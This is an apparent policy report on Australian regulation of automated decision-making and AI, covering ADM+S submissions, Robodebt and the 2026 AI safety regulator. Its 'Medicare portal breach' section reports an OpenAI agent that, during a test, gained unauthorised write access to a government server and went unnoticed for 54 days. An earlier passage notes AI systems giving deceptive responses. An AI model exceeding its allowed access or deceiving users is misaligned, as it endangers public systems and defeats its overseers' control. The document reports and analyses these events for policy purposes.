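### The 2025 submission on federal reform

In November 2024 the federal Attorney-General's Department asked for views on a common framework for ADM in government. Seven people, including Thomas, Carney, Henman and Weatherall, wrote the centre's submission. ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) summarises their case. They wanted the framework to cover all technical systems, with or without AI, and they wanted an independent body to monitor agencies and enforce standards. They also wanted controls before a system goes into use, active monitoring afterwards, and transparency requirements when agencies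 buy software. These measures would help to find faults that affect thousands of people, whereas a right of review mainly helps those who use it.

The centre's summary also says that the Attorney-General's Department focused primarily on AI, which seems unfair. The department wrote that most federal ADM consists of fairly simple systems that follow fixed rules, such as software that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Its paper treats AI as one possible part of ADM, much as the centre does.

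The criticism about enforcement is stronger. The department asked about notices, explanations and review rights, but put off the question of an oversight body until it had developed the framework. A right to an explanation is of limited use if nobody checks whether agencies provide one, and Robodebt harmed people even though they had a right of review.

In *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney calls for changes to policy and law so that automated systems are effective, lawful and accountable. The ADM+S Centre, however, thought the consultation was already too focused on legislation. The two positions are compatible, since an oversight body would need legislation to give it real powers.

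The disagreement about secrecy is clearer. The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions, and its summary, *Automated decision-making reform*, reports support for openness with exceptions for sensitive information. The centre's submission similarly recommended "qualified transparency". Yet Carney, who co-wrote it, argued a year later that transparency in welfare should have no qualifications. He wants people to be able to see the code on request, even when a private company owns it. If no company will sell software on those terms, he says, the government should build its own.

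One of Carney's examples is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a statistical model that determines how much help an unemployed person gets to find work. The government keeps the model's workings secret and publishes nothing on its accuracy. People cannot appeal the result to the tribunal either, because it is not legally a final decision. In May 2026 the government said it would replace the model. Carney's case is persuasive for this model but weaker for software that picks people for fraud checks, since publishing the code could help some of them avoid detection.

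### Federal law in 2026

In July 2026 the government promised a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to regulate ADM in federal agencies. Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the framework was one of several AI safety priorities and was meant to make decisions fair, accurate and transparent. Carney found too little detail in the promise to be optimistic.

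Meanwhile, the government was extending automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. In June, UTS (2026) published a critique arguing that a bill would let computers make even discretionary decisions about support, without safeguards that could prevent another Robodebt. The government said it aimed to automate specific administrative actions while keeping review rights and an important role for human officials. Notices would also tell people when a computer program had made a decision. Carney calls this promising but says its value depends on whether people can understand the notice well enough to challenge the decision.

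Older Australians were already having trouble with an automated tool that set their funding for care at home. For most of a year, staff could not override results they believed were wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes to results that were "clearly incorrect", according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, cited this case when she introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require openness about where agencies use ADM, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which relies on a machine-written summary, also lists a public register of systems,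 risk assessments before automation, and powers for the Commonwealth Ombudsman to review and audit. The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

In its two recommendations on ADM, the Royal Commission had asked the government only to consider the framework and the oversight body, and the government agreed to do so. Chaney overstated this commitment when she told parliament that the government had accepted the recommendations and failed to implement them. Her bill would do much of what the centre wanted, and the register and audits could have exposed Robodebt sooner. A ban on unlawful automation would have added less, since Robodebt was already unlawful. Carney would probably object that the bill's strongest protections apply only to high-risk systems.

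The government is unlikely to support the bill. The Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reported that the government was working on its own legislation and that the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that having a person review the output does not remove the duty. But people will not be able to learn from a general privacy policy whether a computer decided their own case.

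Automated welfare penalties were due to return before any of these changes. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system suspends or cancels unemployment payments when people do not meet their obligations. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had failed to update the system to comply with a change in the law. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always be involved in decisions to penalise people.

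*'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after the department began suspending them. The department said it was changing the software and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. The promise to involve public servants will help only if they have the time and authority to examine a case rather than approve whatever the software recommends.

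## What AI rules has ADM+S asked for, and how do its concerns compare with those of AI safety?

The centre's researchers have also advised on rules for companies that automate decisions. They made three submissions between August 2023 and October 2024, while Australia was considering a law on AI. Weatherall led the first two, and Thomas contributed to them. Contributors did not have to agree with every point, so neither submission reliably shows what Thomas thinks of a particular rule.

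### The "or what?" test

In June 2023 the federal industry department published a discussion paper that proposed sorting AI systems into three levels of risk, with stricter duties for riskier systems. In their August reply, Weatherall and colleagues gave this approach qualified support. The approach makes companies look for problems while designing a system and monitor it after release. They preferred this to relying on court cases after the event, because AI can harm many people quickly.

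Weatherall and colleagues' main condition was that ignoring a risk must have consequences. Suppose a company is told to identify and reduce the risk that its hiring software discriminates. If discrimination law does not clearly cover the software, or no regulator has the staff to investigate, the company can file its risk assessment and change nothing. They thought Australia had both problems, because some harms from AI had no legal remedy there, unlike in similar countries, and enforcement often depended on overworked regulators and mediation. They wanted unions and advocacy groups to have more ways to enforce the law, which would help in the hiring example because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

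The test is good, but it could give a government a reason to delay. It makes risk-based rules depend on changes to privacy, consumer and discrimination law, and in 2024 the centre's researchers complained that such reform had been "extremely slow".

Someone also has to decide how risky a system is. The company that builds or uses it usually knows it best, but has a reason to rate the risk low, because a low rating means fewer duties. Weatherall and colleagues suggested making companies publish some of their assessments. They also suggested putting each kind of system in a default risk category and letting a company show that its own version is safer. The company would then have to produce the evidence, but a regulator would still need people who can judge it.

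The researchers doubted that three risk levels would be enough and showed how easily the descriptions of each level could mislead. A cut to someone's benefit can be described as "reversible" because the agency can restore the payments, even though a person who could not pay the rent in the meantime may have lost a home that back pay will not return. An assessor who considers only what the agency can undo will rate the system's risk too low. People with poor internet access are probably at greater risk, since they may take longer to find out about a mistake and challenge it.

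Nor did the authors accept that a human in the loop always makes a system safer. Human oversight can increase problems or hide them.

The general principle behind all this was to regulate activities, decisions and outcomes rather than a particular technology. A ban on misleading customers, for example, applies equally to a chatbot, a call centre and a printed leaflet. Weatherall and colleagues recognised that this principle is difficult to apply to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The developer may not know how a customer uses the model and may have no contract with the people it affects. But the developer may be the only one who can fix a fault such as bias, and a rule that covers only the final use could leave the developer out.

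### Safety in the 2024 Senate submission

By May 2024, the centre was also discussing problems in AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions. Writing to a Senate committee on adopting AI that month, Weatherall and colleagues asked how people could control "agentic" AI, which carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and keep it working towards legitimate human goals. They noted that the largest models had shown capabilities that surprised even experts, which makes the risks of releasing them hard to predict. They also cited evidence that some systems had given users deceptive responses.

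These points take up only two short paragraphs and are not based on the centre's own studies. But the authors argued that investment in AI safety research was not keeping pace with the competition to build more capable systems, and that Australia should fund such research and join the work under way in Britain and the United States. They also said that most research on explaining AI dealt with questions such as which parts of a picture led a model to recognise it, and that very little dealt with agents that plan and learn from rewards. Some of the centre's researchers were already working with OpenAI and with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, a leading AI safety group, on how models might make more ethically nuanced decisions.

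The centre's most distinctive argument about safety comes from aviation. Aviation engineers know that a system without errors can still be unsafe, because accidents also depend on how people communicate, what they expect and how their organisation works. Robodebt is a good example, since its software did the averaging correctly and the fault lay in the decision to average at all. Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to examine how an organisation chooses, installs and supervises AI, as well as what the model produces. But culture and communication are much harder to test than a model's answers, and a company could pass an inspection of its procedures while running a dangerous system.

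They also wanted the law to treat environmental damage as a matter of AI safety, and gave the subject more than two pages. Part of this is easy to accept, because a failure in an AI system that runs a dam or an electricity grid could cause a flood or a fire. The rest concerns the energy, water and minerals that AI uses and the electronic waste it produces. They cited an estimate that information and communications technology's share of global carbon emissions would grow from 1.4 per cent to 14 per cent or more by 2040. They also cited an estimate that 26 queries to GPT-3 in Australia would evaporate about half a litre of water, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and the figure is a poor guide to current models.

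These environmental harms are real, but data centres need power and cooling whether they are training models or storing photographs. ADM+S's principle is to regulate activities, so the rules should probably apply to data centres in general. The best reason for including the environment in AI safety is that companies would then have to consider it in every risk assessment. The European Union's AI Act already includes environmental protection among its aims.

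### An AI Act after all

In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, with duties such as testing, risk management and transparency. That October, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) supported the proposal in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, calling the guardrails an incomplete answer but an important step that Australia could take immediately. Thomas is not one of the paper's 13 authors.

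They wanted parliament to put the guardrails into an AI Act covering the whole economy, perhaps with exceptions for sectors that already have strict rules. Public agencies could face tougher standards, with no delay. Ministers or officials could update the details, including the definition of high risk, through binding instruments that parliament could reject, so that parliament wouldn't need to pass a new act each time the technology changed. A central AI body would apply the guardrails to government and keep the system up to date, although it "may not be permanent".

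An AI Act is hard to reconcile with the centre's 2023 advice. Different authorship explains little, since six of the 13 contributors had also worked on the earlier submission. A partial defence is that the strictest duties would depend on what people use a system for, so a spam filter would not face the same rules as software that screens job applicants. But the system would first have to count as AI, so the centre's objections about evasion and simple software would still apply. Its separate proposals for federal ADM would cover simple software, but only in government.

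The guardrails could also apply to some general-purpose models before anyone had chosen a use for them. This would regulate a technology rather than its uses, but the 2023 submission itself gave a reason this might be necessary, which is that only the developer can fix some faults. Angus and colleagues seem to have accepted a less tidy law because that was what the government was offering.

There is also a reasonable case against a central AI regulator. Australia already has regulators for privacy, consumer protection, medicines and online safety, and each understands its own field. A new body might duplicate their work, compete with them for scarce specialists, and give companies conflicting instructions. If the existing regulators lack money or powers, the government could supply those directly. But none of them is responsible for checking a general-purpose model before release, when nobody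 yet knows which field its problems will appear in. A temporary central body might be a sensible compromise, but companies may take it less seriously if they expect it to disappear.

### From guardrails to a plan without them

The government had at first seemed to be moving in the centre's direction. In its interim response to the 2023 consultation, published in January 2024 after more than 500 submissions, it said that low public trust was slowing the use of AI and that more had to be done to make it safe. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, reports that a diagram of the harms at each stage of an AI system's life drew on the centre's submission. The government also cited the report on generative AI that Thomas had co-led, but for its account of the opportunities. These citations show that officials read the centre's work, but they are weaker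 evidence that it changed their minds.

In November 2024 the Senate committee went further. The first recommendation in its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) was a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The committee also wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose systems such as large language models.

The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. The government tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the final report. The response introduces AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity (Australian Government, 2026). That comparison is fair but incomplete, because electricity is also subject to mandatory safety standards.

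### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal OpenAI test, the agent was supposed to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. Stone (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that it gained high-level access that let it write files to the government's server. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and a further delay of 30 days followed. The public learned of the breach in September.

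The known damage was small. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, with no sign of access to anyone's personal details. The government found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, which are on a separate system. The greater concern is that a company lost control of its software during an ordinary task and took almost two months to notice.

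Parliament had already set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The breach therefore did not prompt the committee's inquiry, but it soon became a large part of it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in early October. He said staff could now stop a model's training if the model used the internet in ways it should not, and that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

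A week later the committee sent the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models.

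On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It would enforce legal standards for every developer of frontier models (the most advanced AI models) that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Developers' main duties would be to secure their models during development and after release, assess risks, report incidents and let third parties evaluate the models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

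Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the regulator would also be able to penalise companies. That would largely meet the centre's "or what?" test, but parliament still has to write the duties and penalties into law. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of AI-related cyber risks. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review only asks officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, and sets no rule or start date. The review also raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports.

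The joint committee made more than 40 recommendations in its final report later in November. They ranged from a safety regulator to payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported training frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies that do so. It also wanted national standards for the effects of data centres on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Those standards would regulate the buildings themselves and deal with much of the environmental harm that ADM+S had raised in 2024.

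Neither Thomas nor the centre has made a prominent public comment on the breach, and there is no sign that either gave evidence to the joint committee. Their earlier submissions are therefore the best guide to how their approach applies to the breach.

### Which harms come first

The centre and AI safety researchers agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both want testing before release, continued monitoring, and checks by people outside the company. In 2023 Weatherall and colleagues compared AI with nuclear technology, gene editing and cloning, as an AI safety researcher might, and noted that those technologies had mostly not been made available to everyone with a computer.

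ADM+S and AI safety researchers differ mainly over which harms deserve attention first. The centre starts with people who lose a payment, a job or a service because of a system they cannot see or challenge, while many AI safety researchers start with the possibility of a catastrophe. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

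Each group uses evidence suited to its concerns. The centre's researchers mostly study past events, using court rulings, surveys, interviews and records of what platforms show people. This evidence shows clearly who was harmed and how, but it is available only after the harm and is of little use for judging systems with new abilities. AI safety researchers study how models behave in tests and consider what more capable systems might do. They can find a danger before it hurts anyone, but a model may behave differently outside a test, and the worst outcomes they describe have no precedent to check against.

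The argument for starting with AI safety is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Australia's courts, tribunals and regulators survived Robodebt and could learn from it. A system that could cause a pandemic or disable essential infrastructure might not leave that chance, so even a small risk of such a disaster would justify spending a lot to prevent it. The Medicare breach makes this concern less speculative, though it falls far short of proving that a catastrophe is likely. It also shows a weakness in classifying systems by their use, because looking up public spending on medicines is a very low-risk task, and the danger came from what the agent could do and tended to do while carrying it out.

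Defenders of the centre's position can reply that the harm to people on benefits is certain and already large, and that Robodebt caused it with technology no test of a frontier model would cover. They can add that a government that ignores repeated tribunal rulings about simple arithmetic is unlikely to respond well to a technical warning about an advanced model, so fixing ordinary accountability helps prepare for more dangerous systems. The breach also supports their view. An investigator using Weatherall and colleagues' systems approach would ask why a test had access to live websites, who was watching it, and why telling the government took so long. Although a better-behaved model would have prevented the breach, better supervision by the company would have caught it in June.

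The AI safety case seems stronger on the breach, because rules based on use would probably have missed the agent until it did something wrong, but the centre's case is stronger for most decisions that affect Australians today. The two compete mainly for money, staff and parliamentary time, and in late 2026 the frontier companies were getting most of the attention.

The remedies also give power to different people. The committee's plan depends on specialists inside AI companies, who can see unreleased models but may have to keep much of what they learn confidential. The centre wants outside researchers to have data, advocacy groups to be able to enforce the law, and the public to help decide which uses are acceptable, under the slogan "No decisions about us without us". Welfare recipients can explain why an appeal process does not work better than engineers can, but they are less able to judge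 whether a model is deceiving its testers. A regulator needs specialists with access to the model for that.

Neither the planned regulator nor the promised framework for federal agencies would cover a private company that uses simple software to disconnect customers or refuse them credit. Existing consumer, credit and discrimination laws would still apply, but Weatherall and colleagues warned in 2023 that such laws were hard to enforce.
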